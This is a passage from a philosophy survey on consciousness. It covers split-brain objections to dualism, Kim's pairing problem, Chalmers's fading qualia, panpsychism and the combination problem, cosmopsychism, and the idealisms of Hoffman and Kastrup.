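Dualists could deny that the right hemisphere has a self-conscious mind. John Eccles, a neuroscientist and dualist, thought the self-conscious mind interacted only with the left hemisphere. Sperry's picture tests make this hard to believe, unless the right hemisphere could show recognition and humour without any self-awareness.

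Dualists could instead say that one soul has two separate streams of experience. Closer to Truth's *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* considers a patient who sees "key" on one side and "ring" on the other, and argues that if she is a single subject, her two experiences are not unified. But dualists introduced the single subject to explain why experiences are unified. If one subject can have experiences that are not unified, a single subject is not enough to explain why the driver's experiences are unified.

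A dualist like Hasker can say that the operation causes the brain to produce a second soul. This is consistent, but the number of souls then depends on the brain's wiring, perhaps on as little as a centimetre of it. If Pinto's conclusion is correct, dualists do not face these choices, but it would not be evidence for a soul, since the lower brain connections that the operation leaves intact might explain the remaining unity.

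De Haan and colleagues also mention stranger possibilities, such as two agents who share some of their experiences, or a patient with one and a half points of view. Bundle theorists can accept such partial unity fairly easily, because on their view two experiences can each be unified with a third without being unified with each other. Partial unity seems impossible for a subject without parts. The split-brain evidence therefore fits the bundle view better than the simple-soul view, though it refutes neither.

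Swinburne draws the opposite conclusion from a thought experiment in which surgeons transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body. Both survivors might remember the original person's life. Swinburne thinks there must be a fact about which of them, if either, is that person. Since he thinks no physical fact settles this, he concludes that the fact must concern a soul. Derek Parfit replied that there need be no such fact, because psychological continuity is a matter of degree and strict identity is not what matters in survival.

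### Which soul goes with which body?

Substance dualists also have to explain what links a particular soul to a particular body. Jaegwon Kim called this the pairing problem. Suppose two people fire guns at the same moment and two others fall dead. Investigators can tell which shot killed which victim by tracing the bullets through space. Now suppose two souls decide at the same moment to raise a hand, and two hands go up. If souls are not in space, there is no path to trace, and it is unclear what could make it true that a given soul moved one hand rather than the other.

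A dualist might reply that souls do have locations, inside the brains they affect. Kim answered that something would then have to keep two souls from occupying the same place, and that a soul with a location that excludes other souls begins to look like a material thing. Dualists might also propose basic laws that tie individual souls to individual bodies, but known laws of nature apply to kinds of thing, not to particular individuals. Hasker can say that a soul belongs to the brain that produced it. Kim would ask what makes this brain the one that produced this soul, since production is itself a causal link. A dualist could accept such links as basic facts, and nobody has shown that every cause must be related to its effect in space. But then each person's connection to their own body has no further explanation.

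Property dualists avoid the problem. If a pain is a property of a brain, it belongs to that brain just as the brain's weight does. Kim himself came to accept non-physical qualities of experience but still rejected souls.

### Psychophysical laws and fading qualia

Property dualists still need to explain why some physical states come with experiences. They appeal to psychophysical laws, basic laws of nature that link physical states to experiences roughly as the law of gravity links masses to forces. Nobody has written down a complete psychophysical law. Chalmers has proposed that any such laws should respect the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of.

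He argued for this in 1995 with a thought experiment about "fading qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). Suppose surgeons replace a man's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, while he looks at something bright red. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the neuron it replaced did, so his behaviour never changes. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that the final silicon brain has no experience.

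His experience might disappear all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would make the difference between vivid red and nothing, which Chalmers finds very implausible. If the experience instead faded gradually, then halfway through the man would see only a faint pink while sincerely saying that he sees bright red. He would be attentive and rational, yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious. He uses a similar case, in which a switch alternates between a neural circuit and a silicon copy, to argue that its experiences would also be the same as the original brain's. If they differed, flipping the switch could change the man's experience from red to blue and back without him noticing.

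People sometimes make large mistakes about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients have a fault in how they process information, whereas the man with the chips is functioning perfectly.

A more serious difficulty is that Chalmers himself allows that a physical explanation of people's judgements about their experiences could be complete, so it isn't obvious why those judgements should stay accurate when chips replace neurons. He assumes that judgements and experiences reliably match, which is close to what he is trying to establish. He can reasonably reply that everyone assumes this about other people, and that he is only extending the assumption to a new material.

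Chalmers thinks zombies are logically possible, but under this principle none could exist in a world with our laws. A dualist who accepts it can allow consciousness in silicon or any other material with the right organisation. This dualist agrees with functionalists about which things are conscious, but thinks a law of nature is needed to make those things conscious.

### The cost of extra laws

Smart's main complaint was that dualists need basic laws about arrangements of billions of neurons. Chalmers's principle doesn't remove the complaint, because functional organisation is also complicated. Chalmers doesn't think the principle is a basic law. He speculates that the basic laws might connect experience with information, which can be as simple as a single yes-or-no difference.

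Dualists can answer that physicalists need something similar. Where a dualist has a law that certain brain states cause pain, a physicalist has to say that the same states constitute pain. Mørch describes an argument that the physicalist's claims need explaining just as much as the dualist's laws do. Many physicalists would reply, as Putnam did, that identities need no explanation.

Mørch's main reply on behalf of dualists is that people should choose the simplest theory only from among those that fit the facts. Dualists think physicalism doesn't fit one of them, the gap between physical knowledge and knowledge of experience. If they are right, the extra laws are needed, but if physicalists can account for the gap, Smart's complaint stands.

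## Panpsychism: consciousness as the inner nature of matter

Panpsychists think consciousness is already part of the world that physics describes. Most modern panpsychists attribute it to the basic constituents of matter, perhaps electrons and quarks. Dualists treat consciousness as an addition to that world, so they need extra laws to connect the two.

Panpsychism is a claim about experience, not thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, contemporary philosophers do not take seriously the idea that electrons have hopes and dreams. Panpsychists also need not think that rocks are conscious. Each particle in a rock could have experiences without the rock having any, just as each person in a crowd has a mother but the crowd does not.

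Panpsychism had many followers in the nineteenth century, including the psychologists Wilhelm Wundt and William James, but few from the 1930s until the end of the twentieth. Much of the current revival goes back to an argument that Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington put forward independently in 1927.

### What physics leaves out

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Physics describes what matter does, not what it is in itself.
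2. Matter must be something in itself, over and above what it does.
3. Some matter, namely the matter of living brains, has experience as part of its inner nature.
4. Nobody knows the inner nature of any other matter.
5. The simplest hypothesis is that all matter has the same kind of inner nature.
6. So experience is probably part of the inner nature of all matter.

Saying that an electron has mass means that it resists acceleration and attracts other things with mass, and saying that it has negative charge means that it repels other negative charges and attracts positive ones. Physicists learn these things from the effects of electrons on their instruments, and Eddington remarked that all we know about the objects of physics is pointer readings. Someone could similarly learn every rule for how a chess bishop moves without finding out whether the piece is wood or ivory.

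Some philosophers reject step 2. They think a complete description of what an electron is disposed to do leaves nothing out. The usual objection is that this leads to a regress. To understand flammability, we have to know what burning is. If burning is also only a disposition to produce something else, we have to know what that is, and so on without end. Russell, alluding to an old joke about how islanders make a living, wrote that "all the things in the world will merely be each other's washing." A defender of pure dispositions can answer that the whole pattern of dispositions might settle what each one is, as a person's place in a family tree can settle who they are. That answer seems coherent, though many people find it hard to believe that such a pattern could exist without anything else underlying it.

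Step 3 assumes that dualism is false and that people learn something about the inner nature of their experiences by having them. Many physicalists, including Smart, would dispute the second assumption.

In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, Philip Goff defends step 5 by comparing physics to a black-and-white outline that philosophers have to colour in. We know the colour of one small region, the brain, and he thinks it is sensible to use the same pen for the rest. One objection is that brains are a tiny and very unusual sample of the universe. A panpsychist can reply that brains are made of ordinary ingredients. A carbon atom in today's breakfast may be in a neuron next month, and it would be odd if the atom acquired a new inner nature there. But this reply assumes that the atoms in a brain have experience, and a critic will say that only the brain as a whole does.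 Goff concludes that panpsychism is "highly probable", which seems too strong for an argument with this many disputable steps.

The argument draws on Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only what matter does, and that matter's unknown inner nature accounts for consciousness. Much of the view's appeal is that it offers a way for experience to have physical effects. If pain is the inner nature of a brain process, then pain does whatever the process does, and no soul or extra property has to act on the neurons. Russellian monists therefore hope to take experience as seriously as dualists do while leaving physics unchanged.

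### Strawson's argument against brute emergence

Another argument starts from how new properties arise. No single molecule of water is liquid, but a glass of water is. Galen Strawson argued in 2006 that this is not mysterious. Water molecules slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice, and anyone who understands how they do so can see why water flows. The same family of concepts, such as shape, size, mass, charge and motion, describes both the molecules and the liquid.

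Strawson thinks no such explanation could lead from wholly unconscious matter to experience, because no single family of concepts covers both. Experience would then have to emerge for no reason, and he holds that emergence "can't be brute". Something about the ingredients must account for what emerges, even if only God could understand it. He concludes that the ingredients of conscious beings must already involve experience.

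A dualist may accept brute emergence, since a psychophysical law would be no more brute than the basic laws of physics. Strawson would answer that such a law describes the miracle without explaining it. The dispute is partly about how much of nature we should expect to be able to explain, and it is hard to see how either side could prove its case.

The argument also has a gap that doesn't depend on dualism. Nagel argued in much the same way in 1979, from four premises: living things consist of ordinary matter, their mental states are real, physical properties alone do not explain those states, and nothing emerges unintelligibly. He inferred only that basic matter has some non-physical properties that explain experience. Those properties might not be experiences themselves. A future theorist may find concepts that cover both experience and its unconscious ingredients, or human minds may be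 unable to find them, as the philosopher Colin McGinn has argued.

Some panpsychists argue instead from the difficulty of saying where consciousness begins. If nothing can be a borderline case of a conscious being, then experience must have begun with an exact change in the arrangement of particles, both at some moment in evolution and in the growth of each embryo. Any such point looks arbitrary. Michael Tye, a well-known materialist, changed his mind for reasons like these and argued in 2021 that a key element of consciousness was present in matter all along.

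### Panprotopsychism and neutral monism

Tye's new position is a form of panprotopsychism. Panprotopsychists agree with Russell about the limits of physics, but they think the inner nature of basic matter consists of "protophenomenal" properties, which amount to experience in the right combination but involve no experience on their own.

Daniel Stoljar points out that this description would cover nearly every physicalist, since physicalists also think that unfelt properties add up to experience. Chalmers and others therefore add two conditions. The properties must be ones that physics doesn't describe, and anyone who knew all about the protophenomenal properties of your brain must in principle be able to work out, by reasoning alone, what it is like to be you. With these conditions, panprotopsychism is not a kind of physicalism in the sense used here, because it treats a precursor of consciousness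 as fundamental.

Protophenomenal properties are harder to describe, and many panprotopsychists say they have no idea what these properties might be. The most definite proposal is panqualityism, which the philosopher Sam Coleman defends. Panqualityists think that qualities like the redness people experience also exist in matter when nobody experiences them. On this view, redness becomes part of someone's consciousness when it plays the right role in a brain.

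Neutral monists hold that the basic stuff of the world is neither mental nor physical. Ernst Mach, James and Russell all held versions of this view at some time, and they seem to have had something like panqualityism in mind. On that view, a patch of red can exist without anyone seeing it, and it is then neither a state of anyone's mind nor something physics describes. Panpsychists, by contrast, think the basic stuff is already conscious.

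### Objections from common sense and physics

Most people who hear the claim that electrons have experiences find it absurd. Goff replies that people once found it absurd that the Earth moves and that our ancestors were apes. He admits that no observation supports panpsychism, but he says that the existence of consciousness does, and that this fact is very secure. He compares panpsychism to Einstein's special relativity, which physicists preferred to an older theory by Hendrik Lorentz because it was simpler, though both made the same predictions.

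The comparison is only partly fair. Einstein's and Lorentz's theories both accounted for the measurements, so physicists could choose between them on simplicity. Physicalists think they can account for consciousness too, without attributing experiences to electrons. So panpsychism's strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject it, but the existence of consciousness supports it only if the arguments against physicalism succeed.

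The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has made a more technical objection from particle physics. She has argued that a conscious particle would need inner states that could change, and that these extra states would have shown up in the results of particle collisions. This would be a serious problem for the view that electrons have experiences in addition to their mass, charge and spin. But Russellian panpsychists hold that a simple experience *is* what has the charge, or what plays the role that physicists call charge, so there is nothing extra to detect. The reply works, but it also means that particle physics cannot support panpsychism.

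Physicists may also conclude that particles are not basic. Quantum field theory, for example, treats an electron as a disturbance in a field that fills all of space. Panpsychists can attribute experience to whatever turns out to be basic, though it matters a good deal whether that is many tiny things or one enormous thing.

### The combination problem

Critics and defenders mostly agree that panpsychism's hardest problem is explaining how many small minds could make up one larger mind. Philosophers call this the combination problem. Siddharth (2024), in *Are composite subjects possible?*, calls it the spectre haunting panpsychism.

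James gave the classic statement in 1890. He wrote that if a hundred feelings were packed together as closely as possible, each would stay "shut in its own skin", ignorant of the others. A feeling that belonged to the whole group would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and a totally new fact. He also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

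James said this because he believed that nothing ever really combines. He thought that water is only hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, affecting our senses in a new way. Few philosophers would go that far now, but many think he was right about minds.

Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, divides the problem into three. Panpsychists must explain how small subjects make up a large subject, how a few simple qualities make up the many qualities people experience, and how the structure of the brain gives rise to the very different structure of experience. He stresses that a solution to one may not help with the others, or may even conflict with them.

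The problem about subjects becomes an argument in the following way:

1. If the experiences of particles constitute human experiences, then the existence of certain small subjects, suitably arranged, guarantees the existence of a larger one.
2. The existence of some subjects never guarantees the existence of another.
3. So the experiences of particles do not constitute human experiences.

In support of step 2, it seems easy to conceive of any group of subjects, each with its own experiences, existing without a further subject. Goff once contrasted this with Lego bricks, which nobody could stack in the shape of a tower without making a tower. He later decided that the contrast was not quite right, since a philosopher like James can deny without contradiction that towers exist. His revised point is that people don't know the full nature of Lego plastic just by thinking about it, so what they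 can conceive about bricks proves little. But he thinks someone who attends to a pain grasps completely what it is, so what they can conceive about pains is a much better guide to what is possible.

A physicalist can reject that last claim, but panpsychists mostly can't, because they tend to rely on it when they argue against physicalism. A parallel argument uses the same reasoning against panpsychism. It involves panpsychist zombies, which are duplicates whose particles have experiences but who have none themselves.

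### Blue, Red and the larger mind

The argument so far shows at most that small minds need not add up to a larger one. Coleman (2014), in *The Real Combination Problem*, argues that they cannot. He imagines two simple subjects, Blue, who experiences only blue, and Red, who experiences only red. He then supposes that they combine into a larger subject, whom he calls Ub.

Real parts survive in the things they make up. The hydrogen atoms in a water molecule change a little when they bond, but they are still there. So Blue's and Red's points of view must both survive within Ub's, making three in total. If only one remained, one of the originals would have ceased to exist, and if only the original two remained, there would be no larger mind.

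Ub might see blue and red stripes, or a purple that blends them. But Blue sees only blue and Red only red. To contain both points of view, Ub would have to see only blue and only red at the same time, which is impossible. Coleman concludes that Blue and Red can pass on *what* they experience but not their points of view. He tests this by imagining that a part is removed. A water molecule is destroyed if it loses a hydrogen atom, but Ub would notice no difference if Red vanished and the red content somehow stayed in place.

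The weak point in this argument is the word "only". A patch of a painting can be entirely blue even though the whole painting isn't. Likewise, Blue's seeing nothing else may be a fact about where Blue's experience stops rather than part of the experience, in which case Ub does not have to share it. Luke Roelofs argues similarly in *Combining Minds* that experiences can be private in a weaker sense that allows a whole to share the experiences of its parts. Coleman would say that a point of view is unlike a patch of paint because its limits are essential to it. That may be true, but the argument then depends on a particular theory of subjects, and panpsychists can look for another theory.

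### Too few qualities and the wrong structure

The palette problem is the difficulty of explaining how a few basic kinds of experience could produce the vast number of colours, sounds, smells, tastes and bodily feelings that people experience. Physicists describe matter with a handful of basic properties. If each property has one simple kind of experience as its inner nature, only a handful of kinds are available to produce everything from the taste of mint to the sound of an oboe.

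Panpsychists could suppose that a few basic qualities of experience mix to produce all the others, as a printer makes thousands of colours from four inks. But inks mix because they land on the same spot. If one object is red and another is white, nothing has to be pink, and if one particle experiences red and another white, it isn't clear that anyone experiences pink. Goff has also objected that if seeing red and tasting mint were mixtures of the same few qualities, they should have something in common, but they don't.

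Roelofs (2020) gives two replies in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*. First, people may fail to notice what red and mint share because they never experience the shared ingredient by itself, and they do describe colours as warm and sounds as sweet. Second, a single complex experience might have red and minty aspects with nothing in common, just as the same particles give a bar magnet both a north and a south pole. Roelofs admits that the second reply can cover only a few such pairs, because a hundred would require very complicated basic experiences.

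Panpsychists could instead say that matter has all the qualities from the beginning. But there would then be many more qualities than physical properties for them to underlie, so either most of the qualities would do nothing or physics would have to be far more complicated than it looks.

Chalmers thinks the mismatch between the structure of experience and the structure of the brain may be the hardest problem for Russellian monists. Mass varies along a scale, so the inner nature underlying it presumably varies along a matching scale. If the inner nature of matter mirrors physical structure at the most basic level, it should also do so in larger systems such as brains. But a brain consists of billions of cells exchanging ions and chemicals, and the smooth expanse of colour someone experiences when looking at a clear evening sky seems to have nothing like that structure.

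Part of the mismatch may come from how people attend to their experiences. Roelofs suggests that a person's experience consists of a huge number of tiny parts, and that the person mistakes it for something smooth because they can't pick the parts out. For example, something at the edge of vision that is nearly the same colour as its background can be part of what you see even if you are too tired to notice it. This explains why people don't find tiny experiences when they look inward, but not why the experience they do find is organised as a visual field.

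Chalmers's preferred answer is that the visual field matches how the brain organises information, not how the brain is laid out in space. Such a match probably exists, but in physical terms this information is one of countless patterns that the same particles make up, and panpsychists have to explain why experience follows that one. Those who think that small experiences constitute large ones cannot explain it by citing a law linking experience to information, as a dualist can.

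### Phenomenal bonding

Goff accepts that small subjects don't form a larger one merely by existing, but he points out that engine parts don't form an engine that way either, because they have to stand in the right relation to each other. He suggests that subjects produce a further subject when they are joined by some relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding.

He cannot say what the relation is like, and he argues that nobody should expect to know, because people can observe subjects of experience only by introspection. Each person can introspect only one subject, so nobody can observe how two subjects are related as subjects.

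Goff suggests that the relation bonding particles into a subject is distance in space. Physicists describe distance mathematically, so perhaps it too has a hidden inner nature, and perhaps bonding is that nature. But everything in space is some distance from everything else, so any group of material things would form a conscious subject, including one made up of your nose, Goff's teeth and the planet Venus. Goff is prepared to accept this. The obvious alternative is that particles form a subject only when they form an organism. But there is no exact moment at which a sperm and an egg become an organism, so this view implies borderline cases of consciousness, and Goff doubts that there are any.

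Chalmers raises a dilemma for any bond of this kind. Suppose it joins A to B and B to C. If it must then also join A to C, it will probably spread through all of space and produce one universe-sized mind. If it doesn't have to, each bonded pair can form its own mind, giving an enormous number of fragments with no reason for any of them to resemble a person's mind. A bond that stops exactly at the edge of a human brain would be very unlike the basic relations in physics. Even with such a bond, panpsychists would have the problems about qualities and structure.

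*Against Phenomenal Bonding* argues that Goff's proposal doesn't answer the argument about subjects. A weaker objection is that the proposal only names whatever would solve the problem. A physicalist could just as reasonably say that neurons stand in some unknown relation that makes them conscious. Goff replies that panpsychism has enough in its favour to justify believing in a relation nobody understands. Bonding is therefore only as credible as the argument about the inner nature of matter.

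### Overlapping minds

Roelofs tries to solve this with the idea that minds overlap. If a larger subject literally shares the experiences of its parts, no hundred-and-first feeling has to appear. The whole has the same hundred feelings because its parts have them, much as a car has a scratch because its door has one. This would fit the stranger suggestions about split-brain patients, such as that a patient has two agents who share some experiences.

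Like Goff, Roelofs accepts that there are indefinitely many overlapping subjects. The post *4. Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* says many panpsychists want to avoid this. It also conflicts with how people usually count subjects. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Combining Minds* describes how people count them in whole numbers, never supposing that a room contains 1.75 of them, even though the underlying brain processes vary by degrees. Someone who gives up this way of counting can say that a brain contains a great many nearly identical subjects, and that the person who speaks is one or several of them. That is very hard to believe, though perhaps no harder than the view that electrons have experiences.

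Chalmers objects that nothing seems to force a whole to inherit its parts' experiences. He can conceive of all the small subjects existing while the whole that contains them feels nothing. By contrast, a scratch on a car's door is already a scratch on the car. Roelofs needs to show that experiences are more like scratches in this respect than they seem.

Mendelovici (2019), in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, argues that panpsychists are not the only ones who must explain how experiences combine. When someone sees a red circle, an experience of red and an experience of a circle combine into an experience of one red, circular thing. Nobody, whatever their view of consciousness, has a good explanation of this or of how the driver at the red light has all her experiences together. Mendelovici infers that we may not know some crucial facts about how mental things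 combine, and that panpsychists can blame their difficulties on this ignorance.

These cases show that experiences can combine within a single mind. They do less to show that minds can combine, since each case involves only one subject. And if panpsychists can cite ignorance as an excuse, physicalists presumably can too.

### Larger minds as something new

Emergent panpsychists accept James's conclusion that the larger mind would be a new fact. They hold that the experiences of particles cause human experiences but do not constitute them, so the particles' experiences do not have to combine. James allowed that "a curious physical law" might produce a larger mind whenever a hundred feelings came together.

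This brings back most of dualism's problems. It requires extra laws and new basic things whose influence on the body is hard to fit with physics. David Papineau argues that if such minds had causal powers of their own, biologists should have found signs of them in cells and brains, and they haven't. Emergent panpsychists can still claim that experience arising from experience is less of a jump than experience arising from unconscious matter. But Strawson's argument was supposed to show that such jumps are unacceptable, and panpsychists who accept one of them have less reason to rule out experience arising from unconscious matter.

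William Seager and Mørch hold a variant in which the small minds fuse and do not survive as parts, so Coleman's Blue and Red never have to coexist with Ub. Mørch develops the idea using integrated information theory, a scientific theory that ties consciousness to how far a system forms an integrated whole. Coleman objects that fusion of minds would still be brute emergence. When gold ingots melt together, their masses add up, but separate points of view contribute nothing *as* separate points of view to a single one.

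Quantum entanglement resembles fusion. When two particles are entangled, physicists cannot fully describe each on its own and have to treat the pair as one system. If a large part of a person's brain were a single entangled system, that system might be the person's mind, and nothing would need to be combined to form it. Chalmers counts this among the ideas most worth exploring, but he notes that there seems to be no stable entanglement on the scale of a brain, and that the quantum state of such a system would have a structure quite unlike that of experience.

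Panprotopsychists avoid James's objection more simply, because they have no small subjects to combine. They must instead explain how things that are not subjects make up a subject. Coleman answers that a person is aware of a quality when it plays the right functional role in the brain. But most people who get this far in the argument have already rejected functionalism about experience, and Chalmers thinks the same reasons count against functionalism about awareness of a quality. Panprotopsychists also still face the palette problem and the structural mismatch problem.

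### Cosmopsychism

All these proposals assume that small things are basic and large things depend on them. Jonathan Schaffer has defended the reverse, a view he calls priority monism. He thinks the universe as a whole is the only basic thing, and its parts depend on it for their existence and nature.

His case draws on entanglement. Physicists can prepare two electrons whose spins are certain to be opposite when measured along the same direction, although neither electron has a definite spin before measurement. On the usual understanding, the pair has a definite state that separate descriptions of the two electrons cannot fully capture. If everything interacted in the early universe, everything may belong to one entangled system, and only the whole has a complete state of its own.

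How much of the universe is entangled depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Chalmers notes that on some interpretations the entangled system is the whole universe, on some there is no real entanglement, and on others frequent collapses keep breaking it up. Even if the whole universe is entangled, one could treat the relations between particles as basic and keep the particles as basic too. Nothing in the physics suggests that the universe is conscious. To reach that conclusion, one has to apply Russell's argument to the universe as a whole and say that experience is its inner nature.

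Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is conscious. Gustav Fechner and Josiah Royce held similar views in the nineteenth century, and Freya Mathews, Itay Shani, and Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager have developed modern versions. Shani pictures the universal consciousness as an ocean and individual minds as something like whirlpools in it. Nagasawa and Wager build on priority monism. Cosmopsychists do not have to believe in God, since the consciousness of the universe might be a huge mess that never amounts to thought. Goff, however, has explored the idea that the universe responds to value, as a way to explain why the laws of physics permit life.

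Most cosmopsychists come to the view because it seems to avoid the combination problem. If the universal mind is fundamental, it doesn't have to be made of smaller minds. But cosmopsychists must then explain how one universal mind could contain many separate minds. This is the decombination problem, which Chalmers calls the decomposition problem. He thinks it looks just as hard as the combination problem.

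Suppose that Blue and Red are parts of a universal mind. That mind experiences both colours, but Blue is unaware of red. A cosmopsychist may say that dividing an experience is easier than assembling one, since anyone's visual field already has a left half and a right half. But the left half of your visual field is not a person who sees only what is on the left. The universal mind could apparently have a blue region and a red region without anyone experiencing just one of them, which is James's problem in reverse. Cosmopsychism also faces the other difficulties. The universe's experience ought to mirror its physical structure, and it isn't clear why part of that experience should look like a view of a kitchen from one chair.

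In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, Goff now favours a hybrid view. He holds that basic laws bring each subject into existence as something new, but he explains what the subject experiences in terms of experiences that already existed. In the cosmopsychist version, those experiences belong to the universe. The hybrid needs fewer laws than dualism because no law has to create the feel of red or the taste of mint. It still needs laws that create subjects, and these subjects raise the same questions about causation as any other emergent minds.

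IAI's *Panpsychism does not solve the hard problem of consciousness* argues that panpsychists have only replaced one problem with another. They no longer have to explain how matter gives rise to consciousness, but they do have to explain how separate minds and an objective physical world arise in a universe already full of consciousness. This fairly describes the work that remains, though the new problem could turn out to be easier. Bernardo Kastrup, an idealist who believes in a single universal mind, thinks psychiatric patients whose one mind seems to split into several offer a model for solving it.

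## Idealism: the physical world as the appearance of mind

Idealists think the physical universe depends on mind, whereas cosmopsychists think it has an inner life. George Berkeley held that a cherry is nothing more than the redness, softness and tartness people experience. He thought a tree in a courtyard continues to exist after everyone leaves, because God still perceives it.

John Stuart Mill kept much of this view but left out God. He described material things as "permanent possibilities of sensation". On his account, saying there is a tree in the empty courtyard means that anyone who went there would have the experience of seeing one. Philosophers call this view phenomenalism, and Michael Pelczar revived it in a 2015 book. Phenomenalists can also account for illusions. A stick that looks bent in water still feels straight, so they discount the appearance that doesn't fit with the rest.

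The main difficulty is explaining why the appearances fit together. Chalmers, in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, gives the example of a table, which looks different but related from different places and much the same from one day to the next. Most people would say that a single table causes all these experiences. Phenomenalists can't say this, because they think the table consists of the possible experiences. They have to treat as basic an enormous number of facts about what people would see, with nothing to explain why the facts agree. Pelczar replies that a relatively small set of these facts, the ones that express the laws of physics and the starting conditions, determines the rest. Chalmers answers that even this set is enormous, since the laws of physics seem to hold wherever anyone looks. Pelczar admits that the complexity is a disadvantage but thinks rival views have worse problems.

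Berkeley explains the order in our experiences by saying that God produces them. But one can then ask why God's perceptions are so orderly, and Berkeley has also conceded that something beyond human experience has to account for the order.

Some recent idealists accept this. They believe that the world is mental but exists whether or not any human or animal perceives it. Chalmers calls this realist idealism and points out that the familiar objections to idealism mostly don't apply to it. Donald Hoffman and Bernardo Kastrup have developed the two best-known versions.

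### Hoffman's desktop

Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be a blue rectangle, but the file itself is a pattern of tiny switches. The icon is useful because it hides the switches. Hoffman thinks that tables, brains and even space and time are icons of this kind, and that natural selection gave us them because they kept our ancestors alive.

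Suppose a creature needs a moderate amount of some resource, such as salt, and too much is as deadly as too little. It can see only two colours. If it sees red when there are fewer than 50 units and green when there are more, its colours track the true quantity but don't help it much. If it sees green between 40 and 60 units and red otherwise, it can't tell a little from a lot, but it knows where to eat. In Hoffman's computer simulations, creatures that saw in the second way often drove those that saw in the first way to extinction.

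In 2021 Hoffman, the mathematician Chetan Prakash and colleagues published a more general result, the "fitness beats truth" theorem, which compares two strategies. A "truth" creature works out the most likely state of the world from what it perceives and acts on that estimate. A "fitness" creature perceives only how much benefit it can expect. If a creature can have *n* different perceptions, then across all possible ways of assigning benefits to states of the world, the fitness strategy does strictly better with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This minimum is a third for four perceptions and about 98% for a hundred.

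The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than Hoffman draws from it. The creature that sees green between 40 and 60 units correctly perceives a fact about the resource, though not the one a chemist would measure. The theorem also gives equal weight to every possible assignment of benefits, whereas real animals use the same eyes to find food, avoid cliffs and recognise their young. In 2022 Marlene Berke and colleagues reported simulations in which creatures with many changing goals tended to evolve accurate perception, because no single summary of what is beneficial would serve all the goals.

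Another common objection is that the argument undermines itself. Biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils, animals and DNA. If our perceptions of these don't show us what the world is like, it is unclear why anyone should trust the theory of evolution, or a conclusion that depends on it. Hoffman replies that his theorem uses only the abstract mathematics of selection, which makes no reference to DNA or objects in space. He adds that a good theory can be used to find its own limits, as seems to be true of physicists' theories of space and time at very small scales. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but the theorem is about imaginary creatures. The reason to think it applies to humans is that humans evolved, which people know from the perceptions Hoffman asks them to doubt. At best, he has shown a conflict between trusting evolutionary theory and trusting perception, and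 someone who accepts this could just as well question the assumptions of his model.

Even if perception is only an interface, the reality behind it might be physical. Physicists already say that solid tables are mostly empty space. Hoffman needs a further claim, which he calls conscious realism, that the objective world consists entirely of conscious agents. He and Prakash gave a formal definition of an agent in 2014. It has six parts:

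- a set of possible experiences, *X*
- a set of possible actions, *G*
- a rule *P* that gives the probability of each experience, depending on the state of the world
- a rule *D* that gives the probability of choosing each action, depending on the experience
- a rule *A* that gives the probability of each resulting state of the world, depending on the action
- a whole number, *N*, that counts the agent's successive experiences

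A very simple agent might have only two experiences, red and green, and only two actions, staying and moving. Its rule *D* might be to move nine times out of ten when it experiences red and one time in ten when it experiences green. In conscious realism, the "world" in the definition is just other agents, so one agent's actions change what the others experience. Two interacting agents also satisfy the definition of a single, more complex agent, which Hoffman hopes will help with the combination problem.

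The definition is precise, but it leaves out what makes something an experience. A thermostat with a random element also has inputs, outputs and probability rules linking them. Hoffman says that the members of *X* are experiences, but the mathematics would be the same if they were readings on a dial. Showing that two agents together satisfy the definition of one agent therefore doesn't show that two minds make up one mind.

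Chalmers also finds it unclear how many agents Hoffman is proposing. If they are all creatures of roughly human or animal size, Hoffman faces the phenomenalist's problem, because too little exists to explain the order in what they perceive. If there are also agents for every particle, or one for the whole universe, he can explain that order, but his view becomes one of the other kinds of idealism.

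Hoffman responds by trying to derive physics from networks of agents. In a 2023 paper with Prakash and Robert Prentner, he proposed a link between the long-run behaviour of such networks and the mathematical objects some physicists use to calculate how particles scatter. He and Prakash have since studied what an agent would observe if it could detect only some of the states of a larger network. If they derived a known measurement this way, such as how momentum is divided among the particles inside a proton, it would be an impressive demonstration that the mathematics of agents can reproduce physics, but it would leave open whether the agents feel anything.

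### Kastrup's universal mind

Kastrup thinks only one mind exists, and he calls his view analytic idealism. He argues for it mainly on grounds of simplicity, roughly as follows:

1. Everyone knows directly that experience exists.
2. A world outside all experience is a hypothesis, which people introduce to explain patterns in their experience.
3. We shouldn't believe in a new kind of thing if a kind we already know about can explain the same facts.
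4. A single universal mind can explain them.
5. So we shouldn't believe in a world outside all experience.

But people directly know only their own experience, and a universal mind is also a hypothesis. Kastrup can reply that a universal mind is at least another example of a familiar kind of thing. Most of the argument then depends on step 4.

In *The Universe in Consciousness*, Kastrup (2018) compares the universal mind to a dancer and experiences to the dance. An experience is nothing over and above an "excitation" of the universal mind, just as the dance is only the dancer moving. He takes the idea from quantum field theory, which treats particles as excitations of fields.

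Kastrup holds that people and other living things are parts of this mind that have become cut off from the rest. He calls them "alters", the psychiatric word for the different personalities of one patient. A person's thoughts, memories and feelings normally lead to one another, as when the smell of a cake brings back a grandmother's kitchen and then grief. Kastrup pictures them as dots joined by lines, with a path from any dot to any other. In dissociation, some of the lines disappear and a cluster of dots is isolated. On this view, you can't read a stranger's thoughts because no line connects your cluster to theirs.

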